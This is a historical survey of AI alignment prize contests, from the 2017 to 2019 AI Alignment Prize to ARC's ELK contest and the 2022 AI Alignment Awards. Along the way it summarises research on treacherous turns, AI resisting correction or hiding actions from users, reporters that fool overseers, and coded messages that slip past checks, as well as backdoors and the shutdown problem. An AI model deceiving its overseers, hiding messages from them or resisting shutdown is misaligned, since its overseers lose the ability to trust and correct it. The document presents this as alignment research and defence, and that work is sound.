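One reader found a case where ordinary conditioning gives absurd results. Suppose a disaster might delay the first landing on another planet. The worse the disaster, the later the expected landing. But once the disaster is bad enough to count as a catastrophe, the forecaster excludes the futures where it happens, and the expected date suddenly becomes earlier.

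Others pointed out that the two events may not be independent. Military conflict could make nuclear war more likely and speed up AI research, much as it sped up early computing. In that case, it is unclear what Garrabrant's method measures. One commenter thought it simpler to ask Alice what she would predict if the other dangers were removed from her model. Another doubted that any rewording would change survey results much, because most people already answer the question Garrabrant preferred.

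#### Knowledge is Freedom

Garrabrant's favourite defines knowledge by what an agent can do. A policy assigns an action to every environment the agent might be in. The agent knows a fact if, for any two policies it could follow, it could also follow the first when the fact is true and the second when it is false.

Suppose an agent can press a red button or a green one. If it can only choose "always red" or "always green", it doesn't know whether the sky is blue. If it can also choose "red if the sky is blue, otherwise green" and the reverse, it knows.

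Under this definition, an agent that is part of its environment can't know its own action if it has a real choice. Its action is a fact about the environment, and to know that fact, it would have to be able to follow the policy "press green if I press red, and press red if I press green", which nobody can do. The five-and-ten agent gets into trouble by proving things about its own action.

The definition gives odd results for partial knowledge. Suppose an agent has time to check whether a number from 1 to 4 is odd, or whether it is greater than 2, but not both. It has more options than an agent that can only check whether the number is odd. Yet it doesn't fully know whether the number is odd, because it can't combine that fact with a policy that depends on the number's size. The definition also implies that an agent with only one possible action knows everything. A commenter suggested fixing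 this by requiring that an agent be able to demonstrate its knowledge through acting differently in different cases.

Garrabrant admitted confusion about what it means to say that an agent "could" follow a policy. Garrabrant returned to the idea in 2020 with the theory of Cartesian frames, which describes a situation as a table. Each row is a way the agent could be, each column is a way the environment could be, and each cell is the resulting world. The theory defines what an agent can observe almost the same way the 2018 post defines knowledge, and it doesn't require a single correct boundary between the agent and the world.

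### Alex Zhu's essays

Zhu had no affiliation. The $1,000 was most likely for four essays that Zhu posted as the round closed. Mowshowitz and Slepnev praised the essays for their framings of alignment problems and for the "surprising amount of good discussion" they produced.

*Well intentioned non neurotypical ultra assistants* offers an alternative to the familiar AI that wants paperclips or reward instead of what people want. Zhu asked readers to imagine an assistant who sincerely tries to help but grew up in a completely different culture, has no innate sense of pain or love, and learned about human values from Wikipedia. The assistant is also powerful enough to overrule its employer, and it could follow an instruction in a way that seems sensible to it but disastrous to everyone else. One reader compared it to a parent who gives a child every attention and an expensive education but also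 does very odd things.

Another essay is about an AI that stays corrigible and still takes over people's lives. Zhu compared it to a well-intentioned messiah whom everyone trusts and follows. A reader objected that Zhu had shortened a quotation from Christiano in a way that almost reversed its meaning. Christiano wanted an AI to help people remain in control, and a messiah's followers are not in control.

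A second reader preferred to call the messiah a failure of corrigibility but agreed it could happen, because an AI's overseers have to decide for themselves what counts as manipulation and may get it wrong. Dai won an award in round four for two posts about this kind of danger.

The other two essays are about metaphilosophical competence, roughly the ability to tell good philosophical reasoning from bad. In one, Zhu argued that alignment can't be separated from this ability. In the other, *My take on agent foundations*, Zhu interpreted MIRI's research as helping to specify formally what good philosophical reasoning is. Zhu, who had not discussed this interpretation with MIRI, rejected the common belief that it wanted to build an AI from separate modules for decisions and logic, an approach Zhu expected to fail.

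## The entries that did not win, and why the prize ended

The organisers received roughly 100 entries over the four rounds and made 17 awards. People could enter by email or by posting a link in the comments, so the comment threads show only some of the losing entries. The losing entries posted there range from technical drafts to a call for artists.

### What people sent in

Under Mowshowitz and Slepnev's first announcement, one entrant proposed building AI around homeostasis instead of utility maximisation. A maximiser always prefers more of whatever it values, while a homeostatic agent tries to keep a quantity near a target, as the body does with its temperature.

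Suppose a factory AI loses one point for every paperclip above or below a target of 100. A stock of 90 then scores −10 and a stock of a million scores −999,900, so the AI has no reason to turn the planet into paperclips. The entrant thought this would make both weak and strong AI much safer, but did not claim complete safety. One remaining danger is that the AI might keep building better sensors and stronger locks because it can never be quite certain how many paperclips it has. Kosoy's work on quantilization, which won in round two, also addresses the danger of extreme optimisation, but has a proven limit on how much harm the agent can add.

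The same entrant returned in round three with ideas about policy. One was to tax robot use as heavily as human labour, which might slow the race to build AI and leave more time for alignment. The entrant also pointed readers interested in Turner's whitelisting to articles from ten years earlier, which had proposed whitelists and made keeping future options open an AI's main goal. The articles were far too old to qualify as an entry.

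Another entrant posted a whole proposal, *Raising Moral AI*, as a comment. It starts from the observation that nobody could list everything a robot must avoid to stay in one piece, such as lava, cliffs and drilling holes in its own head. It would be easier to let the robot feel pain and learn. Moral rules have the same problem, because a powerful AI might find a gap or a contradiction in any list. The entrant therefore suggested raising AIs as follows:

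1. Build a virtual world like ours and fill it with AI agents about as intelligent as people, who ideally don't know what they are.
2. Watch how they treat each other over a long period, through happiness and loss, and choose the kindest, "someone on the level of Gandhi".
3. Bring those agents into the real world.

The entrant added that our own world might be such a test, which would explain why we have never met aliens, because the testers would have no reason to simulate any. Readers voted the comment down, although one defended the idea as probably the only way to align an AI's values with ours.

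The proposal's main weakness is that it selects agents by their behaviour. As the Embedded Agency sequence later explained, two programs can behave identically in every test and still have different goals. Agents that didn't know their situation would have one less reason to pretend. But even a sincerely kind agent might judge badly once it had far more power than anyone in the virtual world. Dai won an award for raising a similar worry about human values.

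Some entries did not propose a design. One entrant, who was still reading about the subject, thought stories about paperclips would never convince the public that alignment was a big, hard problem, and instead compared alignment to raising children. The rules allowed this because the announcement had invited strategic work, but the metaphor was meant to persuade outsiders, and the judges were looking for new ideas about alignment.

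Other entries were more technical. One entrant had heard in a talk that a 2015 paper on corrigibility was a good starting point for newcomers, and sent in a draft that tried to generalise its method. The method, utility indifference, adjusts an AI's utility function so that the AI neither gains nor loses utility when someone presses its shutdown button. The entrant's revised version was better at shutting down helper programs. It also removed an incentive for the AI to "manage the news" by arranging events so that the state of the button counts as good news.

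Experienced researchers lost too. Mowshowitz and Slepnev took entries for round two in the thread under the round-one results. Oesterheld submitted a paper called *Robust Program Equilibrium* and two shorter pieces on decision theory there, but none of them won.

### Slepnev's warning about black boxes

Slepnev emailed feedback to many entrants, and most of it made the same point. He turned it into a post three days after the round-one results.

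He compared alignment research to building a bridge across a river. On the near side are materials that researchers understand, such as mathematics, physics and computer science. On the far side they can see desire, empathy, comprehension and respect, which look like useful building blocks, but nobody knows how they work inside. A design that makes an AI safe by giving it empathy needs material from the far side before the bridge is built. *Raising Moral AI* has this problem, since it relies on goodness emerging from experience without explaining how.

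Machine learning seems to offer a way round the difficulty. Developers could train a system to imitate human values and use it as a component without understanding it. Slepnev thought this was too dangerous to rely on, and gave three reasons:

- Adversarial examples can make a trained system fail.
- An AI may behave well only while it is weak, as in a treacherous turn.
- A computer copy of a person might behave just like the original but have no conscious experience.

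In each case, the imitation could pass many tests and still be wrong in an important way. Slepnev therefore wanted researchers to know why a component behaves as it does. Yudkowsky had made the same argument about ten years earlier.

One reader thought this asked for too much, because researchers could prove something about the algorithm that learns human values even if the values themselves were too complicated for anyone to write down or fully understand. Another commenter agreed that people have good reasons to trust some black boxes and can't reason about others at all. Kosoy's regret bounds are an attempt to provide reasons for trust, because they limit an agent's losses without describing everything it has learned.

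Companies later did something like what Slepnev warned against when they trained language models to satisfy learned reward models. Experiments on over-optimisation partly support the warning, because optimising against a learned reward model helped only up to a point.

### John Maxwell's disputed award

John Maxwell, who had no affiliation, won $2,000 in round one for *Friendly AI through Ontology Autogeneration*. An ontology is the set of concepts a system uses to divide up the world, and the title refers to generating one automatically. Mowshowitz and Slepnev wrote that the judges "aren't fans of John's overall proposal" but found the accompanying philosophical ideas intriguing.

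An entrant, almost certainly Maxwell, replied to the post about black boxes. Slepnev then said the entrant's essay took several useful steps at the start and then sketched a software design for many pages, which fits the judges' verdict on Maxwell's essay.

Maxwell defended working from the top down, as software architects often do. They begin with a vague idea of the whole, divide it into parts and gradually make each part more precise. Pointing out that a part is unspecified is not much of an objection at an early stage, because they all are. The risk is that one of the parts turns out to be impossible to build. When working from the bottom up, the risk is that a finished part may be useless in the final design.

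For instance, researchers were already trying to prevent adversarial examples, but Maxwell thought somebody should also ask whether a safe AI could be built if they succeeded. The answer would show how much that research was worth and which problems remained. Dividing an impossibly difficult problem into parts that were at most extremely difficult would be progress, especially if the parts might be solved before human-level AI. Maxwell also thought prizes suited this kind of work, because academic journals were more likely to publish research on the separate parts.

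Maxwell was less worried than Slepnev about treacherous turns. If a component agreed exactly with people about which worlds are good, an AI that used it and then seized control would still bring about a world people wanted. This is true of a perfect copy of human judgment, but Slepnev argued that passing tests can't show that a copy is perfect.

Slepnev considered software development a poor model for alignment. He cited Ron Jeffries, a programmer who spent weeks trying to write a Sudoku solver by following a popular development method and eventually stopped. Jeffries didn't know about backtracking search, the standard technique for such puzzles, and good development habits could not make up for that. Slepnev preferred a comparison with fundamental science, and judged an entry by whether it improved his understanding of alignment. He suggested telling contestants to move the frontier forward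 by an inch instead of trying to solve the whole problem.

Maxwell answered that basic research without a goal could lead anywhere, and that engineers avoid this by working backwards from what they want to build. Maxwell and Slepnev did not settle the argument. The award fit Slepnev's test more than Maxwell's, since the judges paid for the ideas that were interesting apart from the design.

### No public list of entries

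After round one, a reader asked for links to every entry. One of the organisers refused, because much of the prize's value came from drawing attention only to the winners. Another reader thought the organisers could list everything and still highlight the winners if they labelled the entries clearly, so that people could decide what to read. The first reader agreed with the organiser that it was better to show only the best entries.

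The policy protected the prestige of winning, which the organisers later said they lacked. But it also made it unlikely that anyone would read the losing ideas and improve them, and outsiders can't check how good the rejected entries were.

### The organisers' reasons for stopping

LessWrong's *2017-2019 AI Alignment Prize* dates the final announcement to January 20, 2019. In it, the organisers said they were closing the prize because participation had fallen, and they explained more in the comments.

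Slepnev said that cancelling had been his suggestion and that the others agreed. His main reason was that he didn't enjoy working on a project that wasn't growing, even for an important cause. They could have changed the prize to make it grow, but he had no good ideas how.

Slepnev did not think a chance of winning $5,000 was enough to make anyone do good alignment research. Ten times as much money might bring in more entries, but he expected most of them to be bad. Prestige was a stronger incentive, but the organisers had little to offer. He also feared that fewer entries would make winning less prestigious, which would reduce the number of entries further.

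Another reply in Mowshowitz and Slepnev's thread said that the prize was still a good way to spend money and that its main drawback was the time it took. Someone asked whose time this meant and got no answer there, but LessWrong's summary of the prize describes it as the organisers' time. They had to read every entry, including long technical papers, and they wrote to many of the entrants. This must have taken longest in the first two rounds, which had the most entries.

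One commenter argued for continuing the prize. The commenter said that four rounds were not much evidence of a trend, and that a fall in entries should correct itself because each remaining entrant has a better chance of winning. If a round attracted nothing worth a prize, the organisers could cancel the prize then and lose very little. The commenter thought the results were reasonable for the money and prestige involved, and asked what would have counted as success.

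The numbers are compatible with both views. The prize money averaged less than $375 per entry in round one, about $830 per participant in round three and $2,000 per entry in round four. The higher averages did not bring people back, which supports Slepnev's doubts about money. But entrants could not have known that the round-four payout would double. Participation also fell only slightly between the last two rounds, so it may have been levelling off, although round four was open for more than twice as long.

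### Other explanations for the decline

Slepnev thought novelty had attracted many of the early entrants. Mowshowitz had worried about this in March 2018, when entries were arriving more slowly than in round one, and admitted that the organisers had not publicised round two well enough. Round two still drew nearly as many entries as the first, and the big fall came in round three, so if novelty was the draw, it took two rounds to wear off.

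A participant suggested that about 30 people had tried alignment research for the first time and then given up, because the winning entries looked more polished than anything they could hope to produce. The participant had felt this way in round two and would probably have stopped if the prize had been the only motivation. Another commenter thought competing against professionals who already had salaries was discouraging too.

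Someone else had lost interest because the prize seemed to reward good work that would have appeared anyway. This person had come to see it as money for the best alignment research of the previous few months and forgot about it until the final announcement. Two others said they shared this impression of the prize.

The organisers had already faced this complaint in round two, after the award to Everitt and Hutter for a paper that was in progress before the round began. Christiano evidently wrote one of the replies under Mowshowitz and Slepnev's results, since its writer treats the prize money as his own. He defended paying for quality. He argued that restricting awards to work that would not have been done without the prize would save him some money at the expense of alignment researchers, but his long-term aim was for people who did good work to have plenty of money. He added that the restriction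 would put every winner under pressure to claim that the work depended on the prize, so nobody could learn whether it had.

An organiser asked how a rule against such awards could be worded. The reader who had complained preferred to leave the matter to the judges' discretion, because entrants would learn to satisfy the wording of any rule. In Garrabrant's taxonomy, that behaviour would be adversarial Goodhart.

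A different explanation is that the prize ended too soon. One commenter argued that if a few researchers produce most of the valuable work, they will win the first rounds with work they would have done anyway. Less established researchers may then see that the money is reliable and start developing ideas that take six months or more. The early awards are money spent to change what people expect. For this to work, the organisers would have had to promise from the start to keep awarding prizes for a substantial time, which the commenter admitted would be expensive. Instead, they announced one round at a time, so nobody starting a six-month project in early 2018 could be sure the prize would still exist when they finished.

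The amount of work required probably also mattered. A member of the LessWrong team did not enter because a winning entry seemed likely to take about a month. Christiano's earlier grants paid $10,000 for a month of full-time research, with no need to win anything. The prize averaged a few hundred dollars per entry, which was a poor reason to take a month off work but could still persuade someone to finish a post that was nearly ready.

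One participant suggested surveying the applicants to find out. No survey seems to have followed, so the evidence for all these explanations comes from people still interested enough to comment on the last announcement.

### Proposed redesigns

The simplest suggestion was to accept nominations, so authors wouldn't have to enter their own work. This might have helped people who didn't realise they were eligible. After round one, a reader said it had never occurred to them that a blog post could count. Another would-be entrant, who had missed the last deadline, thought the prize could continue if it ran only once every two years.

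A more ambitious proposal was to abandon fixed rounds and pay for any advance that met a certain standard. If such prizes were large and regular enough, a productive researcher could expect to live on them. The proposer did not think anyone had tried offering enough money.

Later work gives some support to Slepnev's doubts about this. In 2022 Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, considered a prize of up to $1 billion for solving important alignment problems. It found only a weak connection between large cash prizes and prestige, and suggested recruiting well-known mathematicians as sponsors. It guessed that a reasonably successful contest would attract about 175,000 hours of research. The cost per hour would be

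- $1 billion / 175,000 = about $5,700 for the largest prize;
- $100 million / (0.8 × 175,000) = about $710 for a prize a tenth the size that attracted 80% as much work.

The estimate is very rough. Its author spent about 16 hours on the project and based the figure on the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics, which have far more prestige than a new alignment contest would.

One commenter on *AI safety prizes*, a more recent post about what such prizes could fund, also thought that people overestimate the importance of a big prize. In the commenter's view, organisers do better to look for possible entrants themselves, make it easy to take part and give quick feedback. The commenter cited the annual book review contest on the blog *Astral Codex Ten*, which had found more good writers than some competitions with much larger prizes.

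Another suggestion was to split the alignment prize in two. One prize would be a conventional honour that raised the field's prestige. The other would run continuously and support people without other funding, with any salary or grant for the same work deducted from the award. If the judges valued a result at $10,000, an unfunded student would receive all of it, while a researcher already paid $8,000 for the work would receive $2,000. This would answer the complaint about professionals, but the judges would have to decide how much of a researcher's annual salary to count toward a particular post.

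Several people wanted to reward mentors. Under one proposal, a newcomer could win a flat prize of a few thousand dollars only once, then earn a smaller sum whenever someone they had mentored won. Friends might abuse this by naming each other as mentors. A more basic objection was that experienced researchers were already the field's scarcest resource, and paying them to teach would take them away from research. The objector preferred to have them advise teams instead of individuals, and to bring in people from other fields to teach general research skills. One commenter, apparently Kosoy, offered about four hours of mentoring a week but did not know how to reach the right people.

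Someone, probably Slepnev, concluded in a reply that a competition might be the wrong format for beginners, who need small, steady rewards more than a chance at a large one. The writer thought a flat subsidy for studying and mentoring might work better and promised to discuss the idea with others.

Mowshowitz intended to publish a fuller account of what the organisers had learned, and asked readers to pester him if it did not appear within a month. The commenter who had argued for continuing the prize sent a reminder about 12 hours early, and complained that the three people behind it had said little in response to questions and suggestions. Others sent reminders too, and Mowshowitz put the task in his calendar. Later, a reader looked through everything he had posted since January and couldn't find the account, which he seems never to have published.

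## Paul Christiano's prize for criticism (2018) and the ELK prize (2022)

In March 2018, while round two of the AI Alignment Prize was still open, Christiano offered another $10,000 for the best evidence that his approach to alignment was doomed. Four years later, a research centre he had founded awarded $274,000 for ideas about a technical problem called eliciting latent knowledge (ELK). Both contests were narrower than the AI Alignment Prize, which had accepted any good idea about alignment.

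### Iterated amplification

Christiano's approach was iterated amplification. A person answers a hard question by splitting it into easier ones and giving those to copies of an AI assistant. Developers then train a new assistant to produce the same answers quickly without the person, and the person repeats the process with copies of the new assistant. If every question splits into ten, one answer from the first new assistant replaces the work of answering ten small questions, one from the next replaces 100, and one from the third replaces 1,000. The game-playing program AlphaZero learns in a similar way, by searching some moves ahead, training a network to guess the result, and using those guesses to search further. Christiano hoped that if the person was trying to help users and keep them in control, every later assistant would do the same.

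A misleading philosophical argument or blackmail might corrupt one copy of the person and turn it against the user, and that copy could pass the same material to others. Christiano therefore proposed "security amplification", in which each copy sees only a tiny amount of information and passes the rest along unread. He guessed that a set of 10⁸ possible inputs would probably be safe and a set of 10³⁰ probably would not. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are 10⁸ possible two-word phrases and 10²⁸ possible seven-word phrases.

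### Three paid criticisms

In *Prize for probable problems*, Christiano (2018) promised at least $10,000 to his favourite one to three entries. People had about six weeks to enter, and older work qualified. He warned that the contest was not meant to be fair, because he hadn't explained his ideas clearly enough for anyone to refute them easily. He already knew of many possible problems, so he most wanted arguments that the natural fixes for a problem would fail too. He accepted arguments that relied on far-fetched assumptions, because he hoped to find a method that would work even under very pessimistic ones.

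#### Corrigibility in small pieces

Wei Dai won $5,000 for *Can corrigibility be learned safely?* (2018) and the discussion around it. Dai pointed out that a person translating a sentence relies on knowledge they can't put into words, and that much of it goes unused if each copy of the person sees only a word or two. Dai argued that people's sense of how to be helpful works the same way. They form a picture of the user, work out what a request means and balance it against the user's values, mostly without knowing how they do it. An overseer who saw only fragments would therefore be too literal and would misread ambiguous requests without noticing.

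Christiano had accepted this loss in the case of translation, and suggested that the system could make up for it by learning from outside sources, including human translators. Dai thought that if the AI learned from outside people in large chunks, it might corrupt them and then learn their corrupted judgement, while learning in small chunks would miss the same information as before.

Dai and Christiano disagreed partly because they used the word "corrigibility" differently. Dai imagined asking an AI to make some money and finding that it had hacked into a bank because it didn't know its user would object. Christiano counted this as incompetence. For Christiano, the AI would be incorrigible if it hid the hacking because it expected the user to correct it, and he thought developers had a better chance of preventing that. Dai later added a note to the post about the difference in meaning. The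 criticism still applied to another part of the plan, because Christiano's AI also had to be competent enough for its corrigibility to produce good outcomes.

#### Many safe parts, one unsafe system

Eric Langlois won $3,000 for a comment on security amplification. Copies that see only tiny inputs may each be hard to corrupt, but together they form a kind of computer. Langlois pointed out that simple systems often turn out to be Turing complete, meaning they can run any program given the right input. Hackers exploit this in return-oriented programming, where they can't change a program's code but can make it run fragments of that code in an order they choose. An attacker might likewise find an input that makes the harmless steps of many copies add up to a harmful program.

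Langlois credited William Saunders with the further point that copies which see very little may also be worse at noticing such an attack. Restricting each copy could therefore make the whole system less secure. Langlois suspected, but did not prove, that any practically useful system of this type would be Turing complete. Christiano described the comment as an "intuition pump" about how hard security amplification might be.

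#### Two kinds of overseer

The last $2,000 went to William S, probably the same William Saunders, for a post that explained Christiano's plan more clearly than Christiano had. *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification* (2018) distinguishes two kinds of overseer. A high-bandwidth overseer is a person given between 15 minutes and a day to look at a task. A low-bandwidth overseer sees only inputs from a small fixed set, as security amplification requires.

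Developers could replace a low-bandwidth overseer with a lookup table by recording what the person does with each possible input. Anyone who doubts that copies of a lookup table could work together to answer difficult philosophical questions should have the same doubt about the low-bandwidth plan. William S thought people might find iterated amplification plausible because they pictured a high-bandwidth overseer with ordinary common sense, and then become more confident because Christiano believed in it. But Christiano mainly believed in the low-bandwidth version, so his opinion was evidence for a different plan from the one they pictured.

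Christiano argued that low-bandwidth overseers could at least recognise a picture. He had played three rounds of a game in which two debaters disagree about an image. One might call it a cat because it has pointy ears, then defend that claim by describing lines and angles. The dispute narrows until the debaters disagree about a single pixel, and the judge looks at it. Christiano thought an honest debater could win quite easily. Reversing the process would let a system build up from pixels to "cat", though not in the way a person sees one.

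#### What Christiano gained

Christiano said the entries clarified his thinking and showed him where he needed to communicate better. In one of his earlier examples, an AI first asks what the user's values are and then which behaviour is best by those values. He thought this was a mistake because the AI would optimise for its own estimate of the values and might resist correction. He wanted it to ask instead what it should do given its best guess about the values, so that it would have a reason to learn more. Dai had assumed that the original question already allowed for uncertainty, and guessed that over 80% of readers were confused too. Christiano agreed that he had been sloppy.

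He found Dai's objection reasonable but not decisive and kept working on the approach. Leike and others arrived at the same basic structure mostly independently in their research on recursive reward modelling.

### The diamond in the vault

Christiano founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit, in 2021. Its first report, *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), was about what an AI system may represent internally but never tell its users. The report describes a hypothetical AI that guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery.

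The AI contains a predictor, which uses the camera footage so far and a possible sequence of actions to predict what the camera will show next. The AI searches for actions whose predicted footage looks good to people. Many of these plans are too complicated for anyone to follow, so people can judge them only by the footage. The AI may choose a plan that replaces the diamond with a fake, or one that lets a robber take it while the camera shows a picture of the diamond.

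The predictor could not forecast this misleading footage accurately unless its calculations reflected the tampering in some way. ELK is the problem of extracting such information from the predictor. More cameras might help, but Christiano and colleagues wanted a method that would work in the worst case. They also thought it dangerous to depend on ever more sensors to protect the diamond from its own security system.

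Their starting point was to add a reporter, a part of the network that reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions in ordinary language. Developers can train it only on cases where people are sure of the answer. It could learn to answer those questions in either of two ways:

- A **direct translator** converts the predictor's picture of the world into human terms. For example, if the predictor records what is at every point in space, the translator finds the diamond's position and checks whether it is inside the vault.
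- A **human simulator** works out what a person would believe after watching the footage and gives that as the answer.

Suppose someone asks whether the diamond is still on its pedestal.

| What happens | What the camera shows | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody takes the diamond | Diamond | Yes | Yes |
| A robber takes it openly | Empty pedestal | No | No |
| A robber takes it behind a false image | Diamond | No | Yes |

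The training data contains only cases like the first two rows, where both reporters give the same answers, so training might produce either one. Labelling mistakes favour the simulator. If people mislabel 5 of 1,000 cases, the simulator reproduces all 1,000 labels and the honest translator only 995.

### How ARC judged proposals

ARC treated the problem as a game between a "builder" and a "breaker". The builder proposes a way to train the reporter. The breaker describes a situation in which this training would produce a human simulator instead of a direct translator. The situation can be unlikely as long as it is possible. The builder then has to change the method or try another. ARC wanted to continue until it could no longer think of a counterexample.

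The contest let outsiders take the role of builder. Under the rules in the Alignment Research Center's (ARC) *Prizes for ELK proposals*, a proposal earned at least $5,000 if it handled every counterexample ARC had described so far, even if ARC could break it with a new one. ARC offered $50,000 for an idea it had not considered that was either especially promising or required a new idea to break.

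Because of the known counterexamples, entrants had to allow for the possibility that honest translation was far more complicated than simulating a person, and that nobody could ever discover the tampering afterwards. If ARC published a new counterexample during the contest, later entries had to handle that too.

ARC also paid for promising ideas it had already thought of, because a major purpose of the contest was to help people understand the problem well enough to start contributing. It invited basic questions and offered to tell people whether a rough outline was likely to qualify. Holden Karnofsky, a member of ARC's board, recommended the contest to newcomers in *Consider trying the ELK contest*. He thought making one move in a game was more manageable than tackling an open research problem, especially with several examples to copy. The AI Alignment Prize had offered feedback too, but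 its entrants had no comparable test of whether a draft was good enough.

#### A proposal and its counterexample

Sam Marks won $20,000, the largest prize the Alignment Research Center (ARC) paid, for requiring the reporter's answers to change gradually. ARC's *ELK prize results* illustrates the idea with a series of robberies. In each one, the robber blocks the camera with a screen that shows a film of the room with the diamond in it.

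1. In the first robbery, the screen takes one second to go up. It then takes half a second, a quarter of a second, and so on.
2. In the first nine robberies, the camera catches the screen going up, so a person watching knows the diamond is gone.
3. In the tenth, the screen goes up between two frames, and the person sees nothing wrong.
4. The direct translator reports a theft all ten times. The human simulator reports nine thefts and then suddenly says the diamond is safe.

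The ninth and tenth robberies are nearly the same event. Marks proposed penalising a reporter for giving very different answers about two nearly identical situations, which would count against the simulator. But developers need a way to measure how similar two situations are, and the obvious one is to compare the predictor's internal states.

ARC's counterexample is a predictor that describes the world in sentences. "The diamond is in the vault" and "the diamond is not in the vault" differ by one word, so the predictor's internal states could be very close even though the situations are opposites. An honest reporter has to change its answer completely and incurs the penalty, while a human simulator could have smoother answers and a lower penalty.

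The builder might respond by making the predictor use a smoother internal language, in which small changes always correspond to small changes in the world. ARC doubted that such a language always exists. Even in simple physics, a slight change in a ball's momentum can put it somewhere very different a few seconds later. ARC had not found a definition of continuity that favoured the honest reporter, but did not rule out that someone could.

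#### Helpful reporters and hidden codes

The largest group of winners wanted to make the reporter useful to another AI. For example, the second AI might try to guess the predictor's internal state from the reporter's answers. A translator ought to be more helpful than a simulator because it also reveals what happened off camera, while a simulator only repeats what a person would conclude from the footage.

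A dishonest reporter can get round this by sending coded messages. If it can choose between "yes" and "yes, it is", each answer carries one extra bit of information, and 20 answers can distinguish more than a million possibilities. ARC expected channels like this to be available almost always, so it gave only honourable mentions to proposals that coded messages could defeat.

Entrants who limited the possible wording and checked the answers against each other could win a full prize. To show how their proposals could fail, ARC had to imagine a reporter that hid its code in facts nobody could check, such as what was happening on the far side of the Moon. A rule against irrelevant questions would exclude that example, but once a person suspects tampering, many relevant facts become uncertain too, and the reporter can hide its code in those.

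Another group of proposals built up honesty gradually. Developers would train a reporter for a very simple predictor, where honest translation might be the easiest way to answer, and then adjust the reporter in small steps as the predictor improved. Many machine learning researchers similarly hope that a system that is honest early in training will stay honest. ARC's counterexample was a predictor that starts to develop an entirely new way of modelling the world. Translating the new model could require a much more complex reporter even while the predictor hardly uses that model, so it might be easier to add a human simulator for that part.

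### Results of the contest

ARC received 197 proposals. It awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000, for a total of $274,000. The full prizes averaged about $7,800, and more than a quarter of the proposals won money. The AI Alignment Prize had attracted about half as many entries over four rounds. ARC's clearer task, its larger budget and four more years of growth in the field may all have contributed to the difference. Abram Demski, who had won in round four of the earlier prize, was also among ARC's winners.

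ARC evaluated the earliest entries in January. *ELK First Round Contest Winners* (2022) reports 30 proposals from 25 people and awards totaling $70,000. It says there were eight winners but lists only seven. Karnofsky would have received $15,000 but was ineligible as a board member.

#### A quarter of a prize for a comment

When it announced the contest, ARC also gave $11,000 to four people for ideas they had already proposed. David Dalrymple received $5,000 and suggested passing a quarter of it to Scott Viteri, whose earlier comment had helped inspire his idea. Dalrymple thought he would have been about half as likely to come up with it without that comment.

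The quarter comes from the Shapley value, which divides credit by averaging what each person adds over every order in which they could have joined. Suppose the idea is worth 1:

- If Viteri joins first, the comment alone adds 0 and Dalrymple then adds 1.
- If Dalrymple joins first, Dalrymple adds 0.5 and the comment then adds 0.5.

Viteri's share was (0 + 0.5)/2 = 0.25, or $1,250. Dalrymple believed that ARC had made the transfer. Viteri also won $10,000 in January for a full proposal. During the first round of the AI Alignment Prize, a commenter had asked that people be credited when others built on their ideas, and Dalrymple gave such credit voluntarily.

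#### What ARC learned

The number and quality of the entries surprised ARC, and it found some of the perspectives, tricks and counterexamples new. But most entries explored approaches ARC had already considered, and it had underestimated how often people would arrive at the same ideas. The contest therefore produced less new research than the number of prizes suggests, and nobody won the $50,000 prize.

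ARC admitted that its standards differed slightly between the two halves of the contest and that many interesting entries did not meet the formal condition for a prize. It did not publish every entry, but it described the main families, which covered about 90% of proposals, and explained how each family failed. Losing entrants could learn more from this than from the AI Alignment Prize, whose organisers publicised only the winners.

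### ARC's research since the contest

In its 2021 report, ARC hoped for significant progress by the end of 2022, either towards a solution or towards understanding why the problem was hard. Shortly after the contest, one of ARC's researchers thought that nine months of work had mostly ruled out a simple trick but had revealed no fundamental obstacle. The researcher estimated about a one-in-three chance that ELK could be solved completely in the worst case.

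ARC then turned to the reasons behind a model's output. Its next major paper, *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, was about how to estimate a quantity by assuming that events are unrelated until someone finds a connection. For example, if two parts of a network are each active on 1% of inputs, the first estimate is that they are active together on 0.01% of inputs. The estimate rises if both turn out to respond to the same feature. ARC called this problem central to its approach to ELK.

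In the vault example, footage of a diamond can have different causes. In training, the camera usually shows a diamond because there is one. If a new plan produces the same footage for another reason, a system that could detect the difference might warn people without translating the predictor's whole picture of the world. ARC calls this mechanistic anomaly detection. It also published research on backdoors, hidden features that make a model misbehave on particular inputs.

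By 2025 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) had adopted the narrower goal, described in *Competing with sampling* (2025), of understanding a neural network's outputs better than random testing can. Random testing can easily miss rare failures. If a model fails catastrophically on one input in a billion, a million random tests have only about a 0.1% chance of finding such an input. ARC conjectures that whenever random sampling can estimate a quantity, a method that uses the network's internal structure can do at least as well.

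Jacob Hilton, who won two prizes in the first part of the ELK contest, described early results in the talk *Low probability estimation*. Methods that looked inside a network were better than simple sampling at estimating the chance of rare outputs. The team then moved to theoretical work on simpler networks with random weights, which are very different from the AI systems companies use. Shallow Review's *Heuristic explanations* estimates that between one and ten researchers work full-time on this line of research.

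The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has not announced a worst-case solution to ELK. ARC's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026) includes mechanistic anomaly detection only as an optional part of the plan. The main idea is now to estimate how often a model would cause a catastrophe and train it until the estimate is acceptably low. This still requires a mathematical definition of a good outcome and an estimate that the model can't fool.

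Christiano returned to lead the centre in 2026. In *Returning to ARC* (2026), he calls the programme an ambitious bet, says he is excited about its chances and expects rapid growth. Hilton is staying as vice-president of research. *ARC's research agenda* (2026), by a mathematician moving into AI safety, is more cautious. The writer thinks the mathematics is strong but is unsure how much it would help with safety, and discloses that ARC turned them down for a training place.

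## The AI Alignment Awards of 2022–2023 and what funders have tried since

The AI Alignment Awards opened in late 2022, after that year's ELK prize, with two contests. One was about goal misgeneralisation, in which an AI keeps its abilities in a new situation but pursues the wrong goal. For example, a robot trained in mazes with green exits might learn to look for green things, and in a real building it might skilfully find its way to a green curtain. The other contest was about the shutdown problem, which is how to build powerful AI that lets people turn it off.

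The organisers advertised prizes of up to $100,000, but warned in *Announcing AI Alignment Awards* that most would be between $1,000 and $20,000. They aimed the contest mainly at people who had never done alignment research. An entry needed only 500 words, and entrants could attach longer documents. The organisers moved the deadline from March 1 to May 1, 2023.

Students and junior researchers first screened the entries, and senior researchers then chose the winners. The senior judges who commented on the winning entries were Nate Soares of MIRI, Richard Ngo of OpenAI and John Wentworth, an alignment researcher.

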